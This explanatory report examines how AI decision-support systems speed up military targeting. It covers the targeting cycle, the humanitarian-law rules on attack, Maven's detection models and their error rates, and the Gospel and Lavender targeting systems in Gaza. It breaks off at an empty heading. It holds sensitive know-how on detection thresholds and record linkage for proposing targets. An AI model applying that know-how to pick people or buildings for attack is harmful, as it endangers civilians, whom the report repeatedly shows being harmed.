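# AI Decision-Support Systems, the Speed of Military Targeting and the ICRC's Concerns

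## The targeting cycle, decision-support systems and the law of attack

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that combines data and gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations. Armed forces use such software for many purposes, but the dispute is over systems that help people decide whom or what to attack, when, and with which weapon. These systems are meant to shorten the time between detecting something and attacking it. People spend much of that time reading, comparing and checking information, and some of the checking exists to protect civilians.

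The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation. The Geneva Conventions give it wartime tasks such as visiting prisoners of war, and the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement charge it with spreading knowledge of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, and with preparing its development. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC warns that AI could make warfare faster, larger in scale and less predictable, and weaken human control over force. It lists decision-support systems as a separate concern from autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

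### The six phases of the targeting cycle

Two public manuals, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), describe how Western forces choose what to attack. Both divide the work into six phases, with small differences in names and paperwork.

| Phase | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The joint force commander, within limits from political leaders | Targeting priorities, permitted kinds of target, and rules on who may approve what |
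| 2. Target development | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff, then a validation board | Entries on the joint target list, the restricted target list or the no-strike list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and certified collateral damage analysts | Options for attack, estimates of their effects, and a draft prioritised list |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The joint force commander and planners | An approved, prioritised target list |
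| 5. Mission planning and execution | Air, land, sea and other component commands, and their units | Detailed mission plans and orders, then the attack |
| 6. Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Estimates of damage and civilian harm, and advice on whether to attack again |

In practice, staff often work on several phases at once. An invented case shows what people do in these phases when no AI is involved.

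A force is fighting an armed group that fires rockets from the fields around a town. The commander has made the group's rocket stocks a high priority. An analyst watching drone video sees trucks stop at night outside a furniture warehouse and men carry long crates inside. A week ago an informant said the group keeps rockets "near the market", which is two streets from the warehouse. A block of flats stands across the lane.

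The analyst opens an electronic target folder and enters what NATO treats as the basic minimum, which is what the building is, where it is, what it is used for, why it matters, and a description. With further work the warehouse becomes a candidate target through a target nomination, a proposal that the force consider attacking it. No one has yet accepted the proposal. Other analysts look for innocent explanations of the crates, ask for another drone flight and check the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. An American commander can also send the folder to the intelligence agencies for vetting, in effect a second opinion on what the building is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because the agencies lack the capacity and the risky cases would get less attention.

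Validation comes next. In the NATO version, operations staff lead this step, intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the evidence, and a legal adviser examines whether an attack would be lawful. The commander, or a delegate, chairs the board. Its members may put the warehouse on the joint target list, or on the restricted list with a condition, such as attacking only when the lane is empty. They may also send the folder back if they decide that a week-old tip and some crates are not enough evidence.

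If the warehouse passes, a weapons specialist works out which bomb and fuze would destroy the contents, and a certified analyst measures the aimpoint's coordinates in three dimensions. Another analyst prepares the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the strike would cause, and tests whether a different weapon, angle or hour might spare the flats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that such estimates are valid only for the conditions they assume and that small changes can invalidate them. They also prohibit using a numerical process alone to decide whether a strike with likely civilian casualties goes ahead.

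The commander then approves the prioritised list, rejects it or changes it. Planners assign an aircraft, the air component issues its tasking order, and the squadron plans the flight. Before the aircraft releases its weapon, somebody has to confirm that the warehouse is still what the folder describes. Afterwards, staff compare the result with the aim and assess the damage to the flats. None of this need be quick, since the warehouse will still be there tomorrow, although the rockets may be gone by then.

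### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

An attack on the warehouse as a target on an approved list is deliberate targeting. The force may schedule the attack for a fixed time or keep it on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or come within reach during current operations, usually the current 24-hour period. If a drone operator sees men load crates from the warehouse onto a truck and drive away a few hours before the planned strike, the staff work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

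- Find: the operator or an analyst reports the truck as a possible target that needs a quick decision.
- Fix: intelligence staff turn more sensors on it, establish positive identification and an exact position, and estimate how long the truck will stay within reach.
- Track: they keep it in view. If they lose it, they must fix it again and perhaps find it again. NATO also wants the trackers to watch the movements of civilians nearby.
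- Target: operations staff validate the truck, check the restrictions, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. A commander with the authority to approve the engagement says yes or no.
- Engage: the order goes to a crew or a battery, and staff keep watching for anything that should stop the attack.
- Assess: they make a first estimate of the damage, and in the case of a confirmed miss may order another attack.

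NATO inserts a further step, exploit, between the attack and its assessment, for using whatever opportunities the attack opens up.

The "target" step combines most of what the deliberate process spreads over phases 2 to 4, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the number of requirements can make it slow. They ask for the same general standard of diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept that staff may know the target in less detail, provided the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements of the attack. No manual can specify in advance how much intelligence is sufficient. For the most urgent targets, NATO adds that commanders may have to accept a higher level of risk, including the risk of collateral damage. Time pressure therefore affects the safeguards even without AI, and a faster tool could in principle relieve that pressure or make it worse.

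### What a decision-support system is

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) takes its definition of an AI-DSS from a 2024 report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian law and human rights. The report defines an AI-DSS as a computerised tool that uses AI to collect, combine and analyse large data sets to help people at different levels of command make decisions. The tool may propose targets, calculate the expected collateral damage or suggest a course of action, but a person makes the final choice.

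That covers several techniques, which do different jobs and go wrong in different ways.

Engineers train object recognition models on labelled images and other sensor data. Given a new video frame, a model marks part of the picture and attaches a label, such as "truck", with a confidence score. In the invented case, it could pick out every truck in the town all night, which no analyst can do, but it could not tell whether a closed crate held rockets or table legs.

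Data fusion combines reports from different sources into one record. It is difficult to decide which reports concern the same object, such as whether a truck seen outside a warehouse at two o'clock is the one a road camera recorded at three. A wrong match can add a rocket carrier's history to the record of a bakery van, which then looks more detailed than the correct record of either vehicle.

A scoring model rates how closely the data on each building or person resemble the data on known targets. Someone sets a threshold, and the system proposes every case above it as a target. Lowering the threshold finds more real rocket stores but also wrongly flags more civilian buildings, such as furniture shops. Unless the data separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold prevents both missed targets and false ones, so whoever sets it decides how much of each error to accept.

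Optimisation software is used later in the targeting cycle, once there are targets, weapons, aircraft and deadlines to combine. It searches the possible combinations for the one that scores best on a formula, for instance the one that destroys the most rocket stores with the fewest flights while keeping expected civilian deaths below a limit. The person who writes the formula decides what "best" means. The software will return an answer even if the estimates it uses are wrong.

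Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. Staff can use them to summarise reports, answer questions about a target folder or draft an order. But the models can also write fluent sentences that no report supports, or leave a warning that an informant has been wrong before out of a summary.

A single product may contain all five, and the officer at the screen may not be able to tell which of them produced a given line. Militaries used computers in targeting before any of this. The weapon-effects models in the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual predict damage from the target's size, shape and hardness and from how the weapon arrives. Engineers can state the assumptions of such a model, but a machine-learning system derives its rule from examples. A legal adviser who asks why it picked out the warehouse may get a score and little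 else. The ICRC lists unreliability, unpredictability and human over-reliance on outputs among the risks of these systems. Such over-reliance is close to what psychologists call automation bias.

### The rules on attack

IHL applies to attacks planned with AI as it does to any other attack. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

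Under the rule of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilian objects, or civilians except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse meets both conditions while the rockets are inside. Once the group has moved them out for good, the warehouse is only a furniture business, and an attack based on last week's folder would hit a civilian object.

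Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. NATO therefore describes the collateral damage estimate as an aid that cannot replace the commander's judgement.

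Article 57 of the protocol sets out the precautions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one, and that the law does not otherwise protect it;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

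The same article requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The duty to cancel applies to the crew as well as the planning staff. If the pilot sees families sheltering in the warehouse, the approved list is no defence for continuing. But the duty is of little use unless someone is still watching the target and has time to call off the attack.

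These rules depend heavily on the word "feasible", which NATO explains as what is practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time and using all the information reasonably available. A unit under fire can check less than a planning cell with a week to prepare. Software can raise or lower the standard. If a tool can retrieve yesterday's pictures of the warehouse in seconds, looking at them has become feasible, and a commander who does not do so is harder to excuse. But if the same tool brings in three hundred candidates a day, the staff may argue that examining each one at length is no longer practicable. That argument is central to much of the legal debate about speed, but it is weak where the force chose the pace itself.

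Sometimes the checks leave doubt about whether a target is civilian. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, counts as not being in military use. NATO adopts the presumption for objects, but the United States entered a reservation on this point in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Department of Defense revised its manual on the law of war in July 2023, so the reservation may not reflect the current American view. States that accept the presumption still have to specify how much doubt triggers it. A score of 70 out of 100 for the warehouse does not settle that, especially if nobody knows how often buildings with that score turn out to be shops.

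All these duties fall on people. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a program can do neither in the legal sense because it holds no command and no court can try it. The ICRC also holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. An officer cannot transfer the duty to a colleague by passing on the target folder. NATO makes commanders responsible for targeting and gives lawyers an advisory role. It holds that prior validation does not relieve lower commanders of their own obligations.

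The word "plan" also extends the duty to choices made before there is a particular target. Wolf divides verification into stages: deciding which classes of person or object it is lawful to attack, choosing a method for sorting cases into those classes, choosing the features to sort by, doing the sorting, and then identifying and locating the individual target. He argues that precautions belong in every stage. In the invented town, the officer who decides that night deliveries and long crates indicate a rocket store has already influenced how the warehouse will be checked, perhaps months before anyone flies a drone over it.

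## Detection: turning sensor data into possible targets

In the case of the furniture warehouse, an analyst happened to be watching the right drone video on the right night. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that US drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars recorded more video than trained analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Satellites produce an even larger backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Detection software searches this material first and marks where something of interest may be.

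### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The main public example is the U.S. military's Project Maven. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to process drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this history from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which is based on hundreds of interviews. Google supplied some of the early algorithms but let its contract lapse after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor.

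Project Maven is a programme that includes models for recognising objects. The Maven Smart System is the software platform where people see what those models detect. It also supports strike planning and has built-in language models. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the platform's users at over 100,000 in September 2026, about double the January figure.

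Maven's screen shows output from some models that Palantir did not build. Under an arrangement that began in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, produced computer-vision models for Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, explains that the platform also takes in other outside models. A mark on the map may therefore come from any of several models, each with its own training data and error rate.

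### From raw data to a single map

According to Manson, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The count gives little idea of how much data comes in, since one source might be a weather service and another a fleet of drones. CSIS mentions drone video, synthetic aperture radar, ground-based radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the systems that supply this data use custom formats that do not work easily together.

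The software first has to take in each feed along with the information needed to interpret it. A video frame comes with the time and the camera's position, height and direction. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud, but the image shows echo strength and looks little like a photograph. An intercepted transmission may come with a frequency, a time and a bearing, and bearings from receivers in several places can narrow the transmitter's location to an area. An informant's report has to be turned into searchable text, and perhaps translated, before software can pick out the names, dates and places in it.

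Next, a converter for each feed puts the data into a common format, with the same fields for the observation, its place and time, the sensor and the margin of error. This work is routine, but mistakes in it end up on the map. Feeds may give times in local or universal time, and positions as latitude and longitude or as a military grid reference.

To locate an object seen in a video frame, the software extends a line from the camera until it meets a model of the terrain. If the recorded camera angle is off by half a degree and the object is five kilometres away, the location can be wrong by more than 40 metres, enough to put a truck in the next street. A clock that is ten seconds slow also misplaces a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour by more than 100 metres. An intercept may only locate a transmitter to within a few blocks, and a description such as "near the market" is even less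 precise. If the map shows all these locations as identical dots, they look equally exact.

Once each observation has a place and a time, the platform can overlay them on a map. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told AFP that Maven is "essentially an overlay" (Pigman 2026, *AI at war*). An analyst who notices a strong radar echo in a field can call up video and intercepts for the same place and time without leaving the map. This is the simplest kind of sensor fusion, and it lets one sensor make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, radar may detect a large metal object under cloud, and a camera may show the next morning that it is a combine harvester.

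Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the number of systems at eight or nine in March 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports his later estimate of "six, eight, ten". Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, claimed in a March 2026 interview that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it, which would be 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift.

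Cukor's figure is a round number for the period before the project he founded, not a measurement, although CSIS agrees that gathering data took up a lot of analysts' time. Automating that work can also make old data harder to notice. An analyst who had to fetch a radar image from another terminal had a chance to see that it was three days old. When software assembles the map, the map has to show the age of each item, or people will miss it.

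### Boxes, labels and scores

Recognition models find and label objects in the imagery. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images for training, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. During training, the software adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's boxes and labels are close to those made by people. The Maven Smart System displays a yellow box around each object a model has found.

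The confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly the pixels match patterns from training. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the label is right only if someone has compared the model's scores with the true answers under similar conditions. A model can give high scores to wrong labels when the scene differs from its training pictures.

These models can be very quick. The Economist's reviewer retells a case in which US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. This is one anecdote, from people with an interest in the project, but it shows how detection can protect civilians as well as find targets.

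People still check the labels. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, and soldiers confirmed that it had correctly identified a decommissioned tank. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for validating labels and that the platform makes this quick and straightforward. Validating a label, such as confirming that an object is a tank, is a much narrower check than validating a target, which also covers whether the force may lawfully attack it.

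Even the narrow check can become a formality. Kraus quotes a passage from Manson's book in which an officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A record of the clicks would be the same whether the algorithm was right every time or the officer had stopped looking closely.

### Setting the confidence threshold

A model may produce thousands of low-scoring boxes, so someone sets a minimum score, and the software hides any box below it. Suppose a drone films 100 military trucks and 1,900 civilian vehicles around the invented town. The numbers below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

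| Threshold | Military trucks found | Military trucks missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 112 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 384 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 finds 41 more military trucks but wrongly flags 379 more civilian vehicles. A commander who fears a rocket attack may want the lower threshold. The analysts then have 480 boxes to examine instead of 60, and if the number of analysts stays the same, each box gets an eighth as much attention.

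A low threshold can make sense when people have time to correct the results. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.35 when a model drew boxes on training pictures of military vehicles, then checked the pictures and fixed false and missing boxes. They were preparing a data set, so they had no attack deadline to meet.

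The share of correct flags also depends on how common the real targets are. If the armed group withdraws most of its trucks and only 20 remain among the same 1,900 civilian vehicles, the model should find about 15 of them at a threshold of 0.7 and still flag 25 civilian ones. The share of correct flags drops from 75 to 38 per cent, although the model and the threshold are unchanged. Accuracy on a tank range is therefore a poor predictor of how often the same model will be right in a town.

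### How accurate the models are

Little is public about the accuracy of Maven's current models. The project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and AFP reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The available figures are mostly old and come from Manson's interviews. In Somalia in 2017, the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and more than half of the early detections were wrong. In Afghanistan a year later, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

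The models improved, but some performed much worse in new environments. Some that had success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. *Point, click, destroy* does not define "success", so the drop is more informative than either number. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Long after deployment there, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to dismiss, in addition to any correct ones.

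Newer tests come from open research, where the conditions are known. They usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. A model scores 100 only if it finds every object and ranks no false alarm above a real object, so a score of 30 does not mean that it found 30 per cent of the objects. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The looser of the two common measures requires the overlap to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The stricter measure averages the results as that requirement rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

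*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage that none of them could have seen in training. The 3,316 frames came from a military site in France, where there was some rain, and a snowy test area in Norway. Trees hid some of the vehicles. The models only had to find people and vehicles, and the best scored 29.3 on the looser of two measures. On the stricter measure, no model scored above 10 for small objects filmed from the air, while the best scored above 60 for people who appeared large in the picture.

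That weakness matters for surveillance, because things look small from high up. In an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank hull is about 23 pixels long.

The researchers then trained the models further on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. One model's score on the aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on the looser measure, but its score on the ground-level footage fell from 26.9 to 18.9. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway, so the difference could be due to viewpoint, place or both. Some scores were also low for trivial reasons, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Armed forces that train models on their own footage should do considerably better. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

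Even a detector trained on images of military vehicles can perform much worse when the vehicles are camouflaged. The detector in the Stein study learned 15 types of military vehicle from 360 photographs without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on the stricter measure when tested on new photographs of seven of those types without camouflage, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same types with camouflage. The score was 54.1 for vehicles covered with branches and other foliage and 60.4 for those under netting, because both break up a vehicle's outline. It fell only to 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves most of the shape visible, although that part of the test covered just four types.

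Most of these pictures were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicle was generally still easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart, such as a tank and a self-propelled howitzer. Adding AI-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, and even drawing crude black bars across the vehicles raised it to 62.6. Such training therefore helps if the developers anticipate what the enemy will do. Stein and colleagues caution that they tested only one detector on a small and uneven set of pictures.

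Neither study tested decoys, which cause the opposite problem to camouflage by making something else look like a tank. A model that relies only on appearance should give a good inflatable tank a high score, and a better model of the same kind might give it a higher one. A heat or radar sensor may expose the fake, unless its makers have added a heater and metal reflectors.

### What a detection leaves open

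Suppose the software works perfectly on the night the trucks stop at the warehouse. It correctly places two boxes labelled "truck" and six labelled "person", all with high scores. The analyst still does not know who the men are or what is in the crates.

Some of the uncertainty comes from coarse labels. Liezenga and colleagues put cars, buses and battle tanks into one "vehicle" class, and note that a human operator would have to judge what threat a detected vehicle poses. Finer labels would remove only some of this uncertainty. The decommissioned tank in the 2020 exercise was a correct detection, but in a real war an abandoned tank like it might not be worth attacking.

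Appearance is an even poorer guide with people. A fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight has legal protection from attack, but from above he may look much like a fighter who has no such protection. A civilian may be carrying a rifle to guard his sheep. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, as saying that telling combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of information and that analysts always look for corroboration.

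A model that only labels a structure "building" would not detect a change from military to civilian use. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, according to media reports cited by Pigman, US forces struck a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Iran has said the attack killed 168 children. RUSI cautiously attributes the strike to faulty historical data and human error, and considers it almost certain that AI tools played some part in preparing it, though the public evidence does not establish which tools.

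An image alone cannot show whether a building is a military objective in the legal sense. To learn whether a warehouse holds rockets, an analyst needs to know where the trucks seen there came from, who owns them and what else has happened at that address.

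## Correlation: linking records to propose people and buildings as targets

Correlation software joins records from separate databases into one file for each person or building. It then compares the files with those of known fighters or known weapons stores and puts the closest matches at the top of a list. For example, an armed force may already have records on the number plates of trucks outside a warehouse, the phones of the men unloading them and the building's owner, but in databases that different units built for different reasons. The software links these records.

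### Joining records into one file

Statisticians call the first step record linkage. Suppose an informant gives the name, birth year and home district of a man who drives for the armed group, and the software searches for him in a register of the area's 1,000,000 adults. For each field, the software needs the probability that two records match if they describe the same person, and the probability that they match by chance if they describe different people. The field's weight is the first probability divided by the second. The numbers here are invented.

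| Field | Agrees if same person | Agrees by chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Birth year | 95% | 2% | 47.5 |
| District | 70% | 10% | 7 |

An entry that agrees on all three fields has only a 23 per cent chance of being the driver's. The weights multiply to about 300,000, but only one of the million entries is his, so the odds on any given entry start at 1 to 999,999 and rise to only about 0.3 to 1. In a population this size, about two other adults will share his name, birth year and district by coincidence. His own entry has only a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on all three, because clerks misspell names and people move.

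Multiplying the weights also assumes that the fields are independent. Where relatives with the same surname live on the same street, records of different people match on both fields more often than the table implies.

A phone number is usually much stronger evidence than a name, and it leads to more data. Call records show contacts, connections to mobile masts show rough movements, and the place where a phone spends most nights suggests an address. But the number belongs to a SIM card, and somebody else may be carrying it. If the software has to link the driver to a number, the number to the phone's current user, the phone to a night-time location, and that location to one house, there are four links that could be wrong. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time, but the analyst may see only a pin on the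 house.

### From known cases to a ranked list

The software next reduces each file to features, such as how many known members a person has called or how many phones he has used in a year. Developers train a model on the files of people whom analysts have already identified as fighters and of other people, much as they train an image model on labelled pictures. The model then scores everyone else, and the system proposes as targets the people who score above a chosen threshold.

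For a building, the features might include night deliveries, calls from the address and visits by suspected members. If the software has misidentified a visitor, the building's score can be wrong too.

Two Israeli intelligence officers described systems of this kind before the press revealed one by name. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, reports their accounts. One of the officers, who later commanded the military intelligence unit 8200, published a book under a pen name in 2021 that included a short guide to building a "target machine". His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

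The other, a colonel who headed the unit's data science and AI centre, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that rated Palestinians by how similar they were to known militants, and said the military had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions.

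### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say they first used the tool in an operation in 2021. They say it combines separate data sets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military link. An analyst must then examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

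The Washington Post reported that the algorithms use intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. Proposals that pass an analyst's vetting go into a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of that report.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates that this would be an increase of 72,900 per cent if the daily rate lasted all year, but cautions that the figures count proposed targets, not strikes. The comparison is also between one day of a war and an ordinary year, when analysts presumably gave Gaza less attention.

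Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 in November 2023 linked the Gospel to the scale of the bombing that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported that he and his colleagues had interviewed seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* is more sceptical of the software's role and considers it more likely that machines find patterns and people create the actual target, because commanders would want several human sources to cross-check a proposal. Such checks would use up some of the time saved.

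Political leaders wanted more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped close the gap, but the totals alone cannot establish this because they do not separate targets that software proposed from those analysts or troops found without it.

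### Lavender

Lavender proposes people as targets. Almost everything public about its use in the war comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine. They said that in earlier wars the army had treated only senior commanders as "human targets" whom it could bomb at home. For each target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his house and contact details, and establish when he was there. This process, which the officers called "incrimination", was manageable for a few dozen names.

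After 7 October the army made every member of the military wing a human target, whatever his rank. That created tens of thousands of possible targets, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never routinely tracked. According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the six said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

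One of the six, a senior officer whom +972 calls B., described 37,000 as the peak number of people the system marked. That figure does not measure how many people the army attacked. The number marked changed with the threshold and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. On days when the list ran short, he recalled, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", linked the marked people to their family homes and alerted an officer when one of them arrived. One officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

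About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of the identifications correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target's voice was male, so a civilian man would pass. A female voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake, since the military wings have no women. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human", although an assessment of civilian harm still followed his check.

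One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 checks would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews, if the reports are right, probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue.

The officers disagreed about how long this went on. One claimed that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But others said permission to adopt the lists came about two weeks into the war, and one said tracking of everyone on them began a few weeks later. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes.

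### The military's denial and later reporting

The IDF rejects the officers' account. It told +972 that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its public statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, adds that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under the IDF's rules, a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting him, and an operational commander decides on each strike. The statement contains no error rates or review times.

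Much of this does not directly contradict the officers, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say happened over some weeks in late 2023. An army might not follow its own procedures. The two sides do contradict each other on what Lavender is. The colonel's lecture supports the officers on this point, because he described ranking people and setting a threshold, but +972 does not quote him using the name Lavender.

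A later Washington Post investigation, summarised in TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, reported that soldiers had obtained photographs of people in their homes by undisclosed methods and used facial recognition to compare them with records of suspected Hamas members in Lavender. Facial recognition could show that a phone had changed hands, but it could not detect a wrong judgement about whether the phone's owner was a fighter.

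In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*. This reporting supports the claim that Israel had enough data to build profiles of much of the population, but does not show how any model used the calls.

The documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, followed in September 2026 and drew on 24 anonymous interviewees. Its title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Xu (2026) reports in *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？* that the film describes software that analysed the calling patterns of known Hamas members and searched tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns.

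The film is weaker confirmation than the number of interviewees suggests. Abraham also reported the original Lavender story, and The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* observes that the interviewees cover different subjects instead of corroborating one another. It also criticises the filmmakers for not asking the IDF to respond before release. In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham counters that The Guardian's editors had access to the raw material and that the team verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed.

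The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian replied that the witnesses also included people involved in final authorisation. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF again denied letting AI select targets. None of these later reports independently verifies the figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent error or 20-second checks.

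### How the wrong person gets onto the list

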